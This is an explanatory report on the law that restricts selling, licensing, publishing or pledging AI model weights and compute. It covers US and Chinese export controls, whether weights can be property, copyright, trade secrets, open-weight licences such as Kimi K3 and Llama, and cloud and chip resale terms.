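# Legal restrictions on transferring or pledging AI model weights and compute

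## What weights and compute are, and the ways they change hands

An artificial intelligence company that wants to sell, share or borrow against its technology deals mainly in two assets. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored as a file. Compute is the hardware that trains and runs the model, or a contractual right to use that hardware. Property law, contracts, export controls, investment review and the law of secured lending all limit who may transfer these assets and to whom. The rules of the United States and China matter most because most of the leading developers work there, though English and European Union law sometimes differ. Legislatures and courts made most of this law for machines, debts, books and patents. It works well for servers, but many of the difficulties in this field arise because it works badly for files that anyone can copy without loss.

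### Weights

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Weights are the numbers inside the function. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives linear regression as the simple case, in which a few coefficients summarise the data. Large models have billions of weights or more, and training adjusts them until the model reproduces the patterns in its examples. Besides the weights, running a model requires code that specifies how the numbers combine and hardware fast enough to do the arithmetic.

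A contract may loosely call several different files "the model". One is the checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training so that engineers can resume a run or branch off from it. A full checkpoint includes both the weights and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at the next step. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing data from trained models, points out that two models with identical weights but different optimizer states will learn differently from then on. A buyer who receives only the final weights can run the model, but a seller who keeps the checkpoints may have a better starting point for training the next one.

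Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, such as text in a language that the first training neglected, which produces a second file derived from the first. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, described other ways to alter a model in its July 2024 report on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download). Quantization rewrites the weights as less precise numbers, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models. These methods usually take far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Quantization may change most of the numbers in the file while the model behaves much as before, so a clause that forbids a licensee to pass on "the weights" needs to specify whether altered versions count. China's draft export list of October 2026 avoids part of the problem by naming items separately: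 weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design and techniques for training and running models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Compute

The basic unit of compute is the chip, usually a graphics processing unit designed to perform many multiplications in parallel. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server, and operators link servers into clusters that can fill a data centre. US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, has a TPP of 15,832, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (January 2025).

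The TPP of separate chips can be added together, so a government can limit the total a country receives. The leaked draft that Transformer described would have limited each country in a middle tier to 507 million TPP for 2025, or about 32,000 H100s. Such a quota would make little sense for weights, since a country that lawfully received one copy could make as many more as it had storage for.

Many users of compute never own a chip. A cloud provider lets them use particular servers, or a set number of chip-hours, over a network. The customer holds only a promise of access, since the provider keeps the machines and can cut the connection. Capacity that goes unused in a given hour is lost. Customers often produce weights on these rented machines, which creates a legal risk for the provider. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued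 in January 2025 and abandoned that May, warned providers about customers who train powerful models on their servers. These customers could easily send the finished weights abroad "due to their digital nature", and the provider might then have aided and abetted a violation.

### Twenty-seven minutes

The thresholds at which China's draft list would restrict exports include two trillion parameters (a parameter here means one weight). At one byte per parameter, a file of that many weights is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. The recipient then has a complete copy, and the sender's copy is unchanged.

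Actual model files are close to the size this calculation predicts. The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit storage format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* when Moonshot published it in July, and would take about 21 minutes over the same line. Larger models would still be quick to transfer. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The largest of them, at one byte per parameter, would take a little over two hours.

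A server can be in only one place, so whoever hands it over no longer has it, customs officers can stop it at the border, and a court officer can seize it. It also wears out and loses value as faster chips appear. Servers and chip-hours are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of them gets in the way of another's. A digital file on a hard drive is not, as the law firm Wiggin observed in *Let's make it official*, a note on which digital assets English law can treat as property.

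Model weights are easier to copy than to run. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file is far too large for an ordinary computer's memory, and Dell's catalogue page for the model lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible platform. Someone who has only the file can do little with it until they rent suitable hardware. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests can work.

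### What a recipient of weights cannot check

When a developer sells its model weights outright, the buyer receives a copy of the file. The seller's own copies remain on its servers, in its backups and perhaps on an engineer's test machine unless someone finds and deletes every one, and the buyer can't detect them by examining the file it received. Unlike the buyer of a server, who gets exclusivity by possessing the machine, a buyer who pays for exclusive weights is therefore relying on the seller's promise, with a claim for damages if the seller breaks it and the buyer finds out.

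The same problem arises when weights have to be returned, for example because a licence has ended. The former licensee deletes its copy and signs a certificate, and the owner must rely on that certificate. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains why software cannot solve this: ordinary data can always be copied before it is deleted, so ordinary data alone cannot prove deletion. The paper's own scheme encodes the data in quantum states, which lets the recipient prove that it can no longer read the message, even if the key is later revealed. This does not help a developer whose weights are already stored on a licensee's disks as a readable file.

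Work on changing models after training runs into the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a way for the holder of a model to prove, without revealing the weights, that it correctly altered its copy to remove unwanted information. The proof covers the calculation but not the physical deletion of the old weights, which the paper leaves out of scope, so an archived copy may still be on the device. *Unlearning at Scale* similarly cautions that removing training data from one store does not establish its erasure from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies, and weights are kept in the same sorts of places.

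Theft also leaves the victim with everything it had before, so the victim may not notice. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file." The article also cites a paper's warning that a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

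### Selling, licensing, publishing, giving access, pledging

The law attaches different consequences to different ways of passing on an asset. The table sets out the main ones.

| Act | Weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sale (assignment of ownership) | The buyer gets a copy and whatever rights the seller had; the seller's copies vanish only if it deletes them | The buyer gets the chips or servers and the seller loses them |
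| Licence or lease | The owner permits someone to use a copy on stated terms | The owner hands over a machine for a time and can take it back |
| Publication | Anyone may download the file | No equivalent |
| Access | Users send inputs and receive outputs; the file stays with the provider | Customers use capacity over a network; the hardware stays with the provider |
| Pledge | A lender may take and sell the weights if the borrower defaults | A lender may take and sell the chips if the borrower defaults |
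| Sale of the company | The same company holds the weights, under new owners | The same company holds the hardware, under new owners |

Publishing weights is the hardest kind of transfer to undo. A developer can remove the weights from its website, but people who already have them can go on sharing them. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer can still attach conditions to weights it publishes. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but its licence requires some large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison quotes the threshold as more than 20 million dollars of revenue, counting affiliates, over any 12 consecutive months.

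Access leaves the provider with far more control. The provider decides who may send queries and what they get back, and it can withdraw the service, although Brännvall and colleagues note that users keep the answers they already have.

These legal categories do not depend on whether the file moves. Along with the draft list, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology introduced an interim duty to register certain exports in advance. According to ChinaTalk, the duty arises when a company assigns ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it abroad, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or actual controller. The last of these can happen without any copy being moved. ChinaTalk connects this case to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

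Under the Chinese draft, a developer that runs a covered model on servers abroad is exporting technology, even if it owns the servers, though The Straits Times reports that automatic licensing may be available in that case. The journalist Harsh Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) that the proposed controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A customer in Delhi could thus get the same answer from a server in Shanghai or one in Singapore, but only the Singapore set-up would have involved exporting the model.

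### Property, contract and state licensing

A property right binds everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner. The owner of a stolen server can usually claim it from whoever has it, though the exceptions for some innocent buyers vary by country. Copyright similarly restricts copying by everyone. But under the rule of exhaustion, a rights holder who has sold a copy or an article can no longer use that right to control its resale. Whether weights are property, and of what kind, is disputed, and much of the rest of this report depends on the answer.

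A contract can restrict the use of information that copyright does not protect, but only for the people who agreed to it. The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered such a contract in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than 10 million dollars compiling telephone directories into a database, which it sold to consumers for about 150 dollars under a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a set and resold the listings online. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but enforced the licence against him because he had accepted its terms by using the software. It also explained that a copyright is "a right against the world", whereas the licence would not bind someone who found the discs in the street. Copyright would still restrict the finder's copying of ProCD's program, but not of the listings. If copyright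 does not protect model weights, a licence would likewise restrict only those who accepted it.

Under state licensing, a government forbids a transfer unless it first gives permission, and it punishes those who go ahead without it. The restriction applies even if nobody owns what is being transferred or has agreed to the terms. The permission is also called a licence, but a licence from Moonshot and an export licence from Beijing serve different purposes, and a company may need both. The buyer and seller cannot waive the requirement. It commonly binds people and companies within the country and, under some American rules, foreigners abroad who handle American technology. Copies that have already left the country are harder to regulate. According to Shivam, China's draft would not by itself oblige foreign developers to stop using models they have already downloaded.

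Suppose Moonshot supplies the weights of a future model privately to a cloud company in Singapore, with an export licence from Beijing and a contract that forbids passing them on. An employee leaks the weights, and a firm in another country starts selling access to the model. Moonshot can sue the cloud company for breach of contract. The firm selling access has no contract with Moonshot, so a claim against it would have to rest on some right in the weights themselves.

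## Whether anyone owns model weights

Moonshot would still own a stolen server, but it is unclear what it owns when its model weights leak. A developer can try ordinary property law, copyright, the European database right, patents and trade secret law. Weights fit most of these badly, and courts have hardly begun to rule on the question. Chambers' practitioners' guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), in a US chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin, found that no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights as of mid-2026. An appeal court in Beijing has protected a model's parameters, but under unfair competition law.

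### Why courts hesitate to treat information as property

In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained the proof of an examination paper, intending to read it and return it. The English court held that he had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information was not property that could be stolen. A similar limit applies to the tort of conversion, which lets an owner sue anyone who deals with the owner's goods as their own. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords confined conversion to physical things.

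There are good reasons for this reluctance to treat information as property. The usual wrong in conversion is depriving an owner of something, and copying information leaves the original holder still in possession of it. Conversion is also a strict liability tort, so someone who buys stolen goods in good faith is usually still liable. Applied to information, the same rule would make people liable for downloading a file that, unknown to them, had been wrongfully taken. Legislatures have also given copyright and patents expiry dates and exceptions, which a general property right in information would bypass.

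The US Supreme Court split over whether news can be owned in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). International News Service had copied the Associated Press's war reports and sold them to its own newspapers. The majority gave the Associated Press what it called quasi property, a right to stop a competitor from selling its news but not to stop the public from repeating it. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, wrote that knowledge becomes "free as the air to common use" once its holder voluntarily communicates it.

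Since *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), English courts had divided personal property into things in possession, such as a car, and things in action, such as a debt, which a person can enforce only by suing. Crypto-tokens fit neither class. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law on 2 December 2025, has one operative provision. Under it, a thing, including a digital one, "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights" merely because it falls outside both classes (Clyde & Co, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, 2025).

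The Act removes an objection but does not make any particular asset property. McCay, in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation*, points out that the third category is defined only as whatever falls outside the other two, so its scope is still open. Judges must decide what belongs in it. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) says they have traditionally looked for things that are definable, identifiable, transferable, capable of exclusive control, reasonably permanent, and rivalrous. A weights file easily meets the first few criteria, since a short digital fingerprint can identify it exactly. A developer that keeps every copy on its own servers arguably has exclusive control too. But the file is not rivalrous, unlike a server or a bitcoin, which its holder can spend only once. No known English judgment tests model weights against these criteria,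 and the Act gives judges no new reason to relax them.

### Copyright

Copyright would suit developers best. It binds even people who have no contract with the developer, and since sending someone weights means making a copy, it would give the developer a say over almost every transfer.

In the United States, the first obstacle to copyright in model weights is the requirement of a human author. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in 2019 to register a picture, naming his AI system as its sole author and describing the work as created autonomously by machine. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves that ruling in place without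 endorsing either side.

The ruling does not settle whether weights can be copyrighted, because Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, whereas people at an AI developer choose the training data, design the architecture, set the training objective and decide when to stop. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, nonetheless think that copyright is unlikely to protect weights in most cases. They start from the Copyright Office's position that a person who prompts an image generator resembles a client who tells a commissioned artist what to make but does not form the work. Engineers control a model's general behaviour in much the same way, while an automated process sets each of its billions of weights. On this view, the human choices behind a model are too remote from the expression for copyright to protect the weights.

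Even if a court found enough authorship, a second obstacle would remain, because US copyright does not protect any process, system or method of operation, however it is written down. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not extend to the system. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights are also unprotected, because they are internal states that enable prediction and nobody reads them as expression.

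The best argument that copyright protects weights compares them to ordinary software. Object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes, is also functional and unreadable, yet in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court held that copying it infringes copyright. Someone who downloads weights copies the whole file verbatim, just as Franklin copied Apple's programs. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler mechanically translates object code from source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. This seems right for a model trained from scratch on open-web data, though it depends on how much authorship a court would find in the design of a training run, which courts have not had to decide.

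A developer might instead call the weights a compilation, just as an anthology can have its own copyright although the editor wrote none of the poems. The selection of training data must show some creativity, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated scraping and filtering do. Even if a dataset qualifies, a model trained on it rarely resembles it enough to count as a derivative work. The argument is also dangerous for the developer, because saying that the weights contain the training data concedes what authors and publishers allege when they sue AI companies.

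In Europe, Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, raises similar doubts because weights are numerical values rather than text in a programming language, and no programmer controls what those values turn out to be. He acknowledges, however, that compiled code is numerical too. The United Kingdom has an unusual rule that might help developers. Under section 9(3) of its copyright statute, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. According to AIMultiple's *Generative AI Copyright*, this protection has been proposed for removal but remains in force until Parliament acts. A work must still be original, however, and English courts look for someone's free and creative choices, so developers face a difficulty similar to the American one.

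### The database right and patents

The EU has a separate right that rewards investment rather than creativity. Under the 1996 Database Directive, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it, usually for 15 years. The right applies even to people who have no contract with its holder. A model that was expensive to train may seem to qualify, and Sousa e Silva treats such a model as a strong candidate for protection.

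The argument that the EU Database Directive protects model weights faces two difficulties. The Directive defines a database as a collection of independent materials that a user can access individually. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean materials that keep their informative value when separated from one another, as the entries in a fixture list do. A single weight has no informative value by itself, because it has an effect only in combination with the others. The Directive also requires investment in obtaining existing materials. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the court excluded money spent on creating the data, and training arguably creates weights rather than collecting them. Even if a court accepted the argument, the right belongs only to makers with a sufficient connection to the EU. Mistral might benefit, but Moonshot, OpenAI and Meta's American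 parent could not rely on it directly. The United States has no equivalent right.

Patents protect inventions, and model weights are a list of numbers, not an invention. Chambers cites *Digitech Image Technologies v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), in which the Federal Circuit, the US patent appeals court, found that bare data falls outside every category that a patent can cover. A developer can still patent a new method of training or running models if it improves how the computer works. The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) made such applications easier. The court held that a neural network is a "program for a computer", which patent law excludes "as such", but that a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware. The claimed invention must still be new and inventive. Developers may cite the holding that a neural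 network is a program in a copyright dispute, since English copyright protects programs as literary works, but the judges were interpreting a patent treaty, not copyright law.

A patent on a method gives a developer little control over copies of its model weights. Someone who copies weights does not repeat the training, so a patent on the training method may not cover them. A patent on the way a model runs could cover anyone who runs it, whoever trained the weights, but only in countries where the developer holds such a patent. *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007) shows how easily copying abroad can avoid US patent rules on exports. Microsoft sent master copies of Windows abroad, where manufacturers made and installed further copies. The US Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied the installed copies from the United States, so it had not broken a rule against exporting the components of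 a patented invention. A patent application also makes the invention public, which may harm a developer more than the patent helps.

### Trade secrets and unfair competition

Trade secret protection requires neither an author nor an invention. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it, provided the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Unpublished weights fit this definition well, since they are valuable largely because competitors don't have them, and they can't be worked out from public documents. Chambers lists the precautions that courts look for, including tiered access, encryption, monitoring for extraction, procedures for departing staff, and confidentiality agreements. A developer can give weights to a cloud host or a customer without losing protection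 if the recipient is bound to secrecy. Most US states have similar statutes, and the EU and the United Kingdom apply a comparable test.

Trade secret law prohibits a narrower range of conduct than copyright does. It stops only *misappropriation*, which means acquiring the secret by improper means, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty or with reason to know that somebody else obtained it improperly. A rival that independently trains an equally good model does not violate it. US courts treat trade secrets as property for some purposes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for taking one. The Court also explained that the property interest ends when the holder discloses the secret to people who have no duty to protect it. A developer that publishes its weights therefore permanently loses this protection.

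Chinese courts have gone further, protecting a model that a competitor copied. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had used artists' drawings and matching real-life data to train a model that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters. Yiruike, which ran an app called B612, later launched a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models' architecture and the data in their convolutional layers highly identical, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (National Law Review, 2025). It held that Douyin's investment, and the commercial advantage it had gained, gave it a competitive interest in the architecture and parameters, and that taking them breached the industry's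 business ethics. The court declined to base protection on copyright.

This comes close to the quasi property right of 1918. It gives a company a claim against a rival that takes what the company paid to develop, but not an ownership right against everyone. China's Supreme People's Court included the case in its September 2025 list of typical unfair competition cases, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Chinese courts use such lists to keep their decisions consistent, so the ruling is likely to influence courts outside Beijing. But the case concerned a small effects model and two competing apps, and it offers little guidance on a stranger who merely passes a file on.

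### Is a licence of published weights only a contract?

Open-source software licences depend on copyright. The owner permits copying on conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses the permission and becomes an infringer, whether or not they agreed to a contract. The US Federal Circuit enforced an open-source licence on this basis in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). If no copyright exists in the weights, there is no permission to withdraw. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the developer then has only a contract claim, which, like ProCD's, cannot be used against people who never agreed to the contract. They note that users regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence changed or missing, so the next person to download may never see the original terms.

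The contract claim may fail in the United States. Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, and this preemption can apply even when copyright does not protect the material. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected a claim that Google had breached Genius's terms by copying the website's transcriptions of song lyrics it did not own. A California district judge went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), reasoning that mass-market terms against copying public posts would create a private copyright system that conflicts with the one Congress enacted. A developer that forbids copying of uncopyrightable weights faces the same objection.

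One reply is that the Seventh Circuit's approach in *ProCD* is still good law, and a number of other appeals courts also decline to treat contracts as displaced by copyright law. Stricter courts still tend to enforce a promise to pay, and Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on harmful uses to fare better than bans on competition. A developer can also point to copyright in the code it publishes with the weights, though this helps little because users can run the weights with other software. The most practical reply is probably that the question is still open. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) calls copyright in weights unlikely but finds no settled precedent, and a large company that wants to build a product on a model has little reason to become the test case.

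The licensors have reasons to avoid court as well. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, though some accounts had been suspended. A developer that had scraped the web for its training data might not want a strong precedent for enforcing website terms. McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, worries instead that contracts will work too well. He wants courts to look harder at terms that give a vendor exclusive control over learning that copyright law deliberately left unowned.

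### Who can stop a further transfer

If the developer of a frontier model has never released the weights, it can use a trade secret claim, and usually a confidentiality agreement, to stop an employee, contractor or spy from passing them on. Timing matters more for weights than for a server. US courts can act against threatened misappropriation before any copy leaves, and in extraordinary circumstances they can order officers to seize property without warning the defendant, to prevent a secret from spreading. Copyright adds little to this protection, even if it covers weights.

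A developer's trade secret claim is weaker against a stranger who holds a leaked copy. The developer has a claim only if the stranger knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the file improperly. A warning letter can give the stranger that knowledge from then on. But if thousands of people have already downloaded the file, a court may find that no secret is left to protect. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an injunction against a man who had reposted code for decrypting DVDs, because the code had already spread so widely online. The original leaker is still liable for damages. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the company relied on copyright and sent the code-hosting site GitHub a notice of claimed infringement. Such a notice can get material taken down without a court deciding whether the copyright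 exists.

Moonshot's best claim against the foreign firm selling its leaked model is therefore for trade secret misappropriation, if the firm had reason to know of the leak and the weights had not spread widely. World Trade Organization members must protect undisclosed information against such conduct, so Moonshot could sue where the firm operates. It might also sue in the United States if the firm sold access there. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit applied the federal trade secret statute to a foreign company's worldwide sales because the company had marketed the products at American trade shows.

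The developer of a published open-weight model has no trade secret in the weights. It can enforce the licence against people who accepted it, and it can assert a copyright or a European database right that no court has confirmed. Someone whose work the model copies may have a better claim. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, downloading the weights itself infringes that work, so a novelist or a record company could object to a transfer that the developer allows. Courts disagree on whether models do contain copies. In November 2025 the English High Court held, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store or reproduce them. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026.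 In a first-instance ruling against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, which is not final, a Munich court treated the weights as something that could infringe, according to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026).

When one company fine-tunes another's model, both may have rights in the result. If a hospital company fine-tunes a published model on its own records and keeps the new weights private, they can be its trade secret even though the original weights were public, in which case it can sue an employee who leaks them. The original developer's control depends on its licence. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for instance, leaves users owning the modifications they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. US copyright would give Meta some control over the modified version only if the original weights contained protected expression. If the company instead fine-tunes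 a closed model through the provider's service, the provider normally keeps the new weights, and the service agreement determines whether the customer can take them elsewhere.

The result changes when the original weights were secret. Someone who fine-tunes stolen weights is still using the secret, so the original owner keeps its claim, though the changes may make the copying harder to prove. The Douyin case suggests that a court might compare the models' architecture and layer data, then ask the defendant to account for the similarities. In China, the original developer may also be able to claim unfair competition if the fine-tuner competes with it. An American developer that had published its weights would have no such general claim and would have to show that the fine-tuner had agreed to its licence.

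## Licence terms and contracts that forbid passing weights or compute on

A developer that has published its weights controls their later use and transfer mainly through the licence. Some licences let anyone sell copies, while others allow copying but exclude certain companies. Suppliers that sell only access to a model, or only computing capacity, usually forbid customers to resell it.

### Licences for published weights

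The MIT licence, a short software licence that many model developers have adopted, allows "any person obtaining a copy" to distribute the work and "sublicense, and/or sell copies" of it. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) reuses this standard wording. Under the MIT licence, someone who receives the file third-hand has the same permission as the first person to download it, and need only keep the notice with it. Apache 2.0, another software licence, has a similar effect, but it also licenses the contributors' patents and makes its grant irrevocable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licences on 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models, most often Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63).

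These licences mainly grant permission under copyright, which may not cover weights. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, released OpenMDW 1.1 in May 2026 to address this. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains, OpenMDW licenses any copyright, patent, database right or trade secret in whatever the publisher releases, and Nvidia has adopted it in place of its own custom terms. A recipient loses these rights if it joins a lawsuit claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright, whereas comparable clauses in open-source licences typically cover only patent claims. A newspaper that uses an OpenMDW model could therefore lose its permission if it sues the developer, claiming that the model infringes copyright in its articles, though it would lose little if no right protects the weights.

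Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* grants a "non-transferable" permission, so a licensee cannot hand over its own licence to another company. It can still give others copies of the model if it includes the agreement and an attribution notice. Recipients become licensees themselves when they use the model, because the agreement treats use as acceptance.

Some recipients cannot get that permission. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company needs separate approval if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. Meta's policy for Llama 4 also withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. If an American licensee passes such a model to a firm based in Paris, that firm gets no licence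 from Meta, though it may still use a product that contains the model.

More recent licences focus on cloud companies that host a model for others. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name, as Willison recounts, whereas the Kimi K3 licence requires the separate agreement described earlier. This requirement applies to "model as a service" businesses, whose customers can "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. It does not apply to companies that build Kimi K3 into a specific feature of their own product or only relay requests to another host.

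Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. They expect companies that use Kimi K3 internally to pay nothing, which seems right for most. But a large hosting business needs an agreement with Moonshot AI for "any commercial purpose". On that wording, Amazon would need one even to use the model in its own accounts department.

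Meta has since adopted the same figure. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, businesses with more than 20 million dollars in yearly revenue must sign a commercial licence before offering others access to Muse Spark Open, Meta's large open-weight model of 2026. Meta had released a much smaller model, Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 that August, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but later released its R1 model under the MIT licence, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025).

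A research-only licence restricts what the model may be used for. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* lists the first LLaMA, from February 2023, as open to research but closed to commercial use. Cohere, a Canadian developer, published its Command R weights in 2024 under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share copies for non-commercial purposes. The terms of that licence do not restrict any use that would be lawful without permission. If neither copyright nor a database right protects the weights, the licence's ban on commercial use has no effect, and Cohere would have to rely on whatever other terms the user accepted.

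### Terms for access, cloud capacity and chip software

A customer of a closed model never receives the weights, so the provider's terms govern who may use the service. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from reselling the service without approval. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended Anthropic's regional restrictions to cover ownership. The company now refuses to serve companies whose ownership subjects them to control from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places.

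Anthropic explained that Chinese companies had been using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It feared that they would build military or intelligence applications, or train competing models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. Under the rule, a Singapore company that signed up lawfully would become ineligible if a Shanghai firm bought most of its shares, even though the same company still holds the account. Anthropic can enforce this without a court by closing the account, but it has to find out who owns the customer, which is harder when the shares are held through several holding companies.

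Cloud contracts restrict capacity in a similar way. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement forbids customers from reselling its services and from assigning the agreement without Amazon's consent, though Amazon may assign the agreement when it sells the business. A customer can still train a model on rented servers and sell the model, because the model is the customer's own product. Amazon also makes an exception for certain long-term server reservations, letting customers sell the unused part to each other on a marketplace it runs.

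Chips come with software that has its own licence terms. Nvidia's licences generally do not let a user sell or transfer its drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a chip. This rarely obstructs a resale, since the chip's new owner can download the driver and accept the licence. Restrictions on use matter more. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for its consumer GeForce cards to say that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception for blockchain processing. Apart from that exception, a data centre that buys second-hand GeForce cards has no licence to run Nvidia's driver on them.

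### Reselling a chip

Nvidia could not impose the same limit on later owners through its patents on the cards. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a patent holder's decision to sell an article exhausts its patent rights in it, whatever restrictions it attaches and wherever the sale takes place. Lexmark had sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies, including Impression Products, bought the empties, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breach of contract, but it had no contract with Impression Products.

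If Nvidia sells an H100 to a US cloud company that promises not to resell it, and the company resells it anyway, Nvidia can claim damages from the company. Nvidia cannot use patent law to stop the new owner from using or reselling the chip, though export controls may still forbid the sale.

Under European law, by contrast, a sale exhausts a patent only if the holder, or someone with its consent, first put the article on the market within the European Economic Area. A manufacturer with European patents could therefore try to block second-hand chips it originally sold in Asia. China's patent statute is closer to the American rule, since it permits people to import and resell an article after the patent holder has sold it.

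### Reselling a weights file

Copyright has a similar rule, called the first-sale doctrine in the United States, but it protects only someone who owns a copy. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), Timothy Vernor bought used copies of the design program AutoCAD from an architecture firm and offered them on eBay. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a software user is a licensee rather than an owner when the copyright holder calls the transaction a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software, and imposes notable restrictions on its use. Autodesk had done all three, so the firm was only a licensee and could not make Vernor the owner of the discs.

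The same test would favour a developer that supplies weights privately. If its agreement is called a licence, forbids transfer and limits what the customer may do, the customer cannot rely on the first-sale doctrine to sell its copy. But a court would reach this question only if copyright protected the weights. If it did not, the developer would have to rely on the contract and trade secret law, and a buyer like Vernor would not need a first-sale defence.

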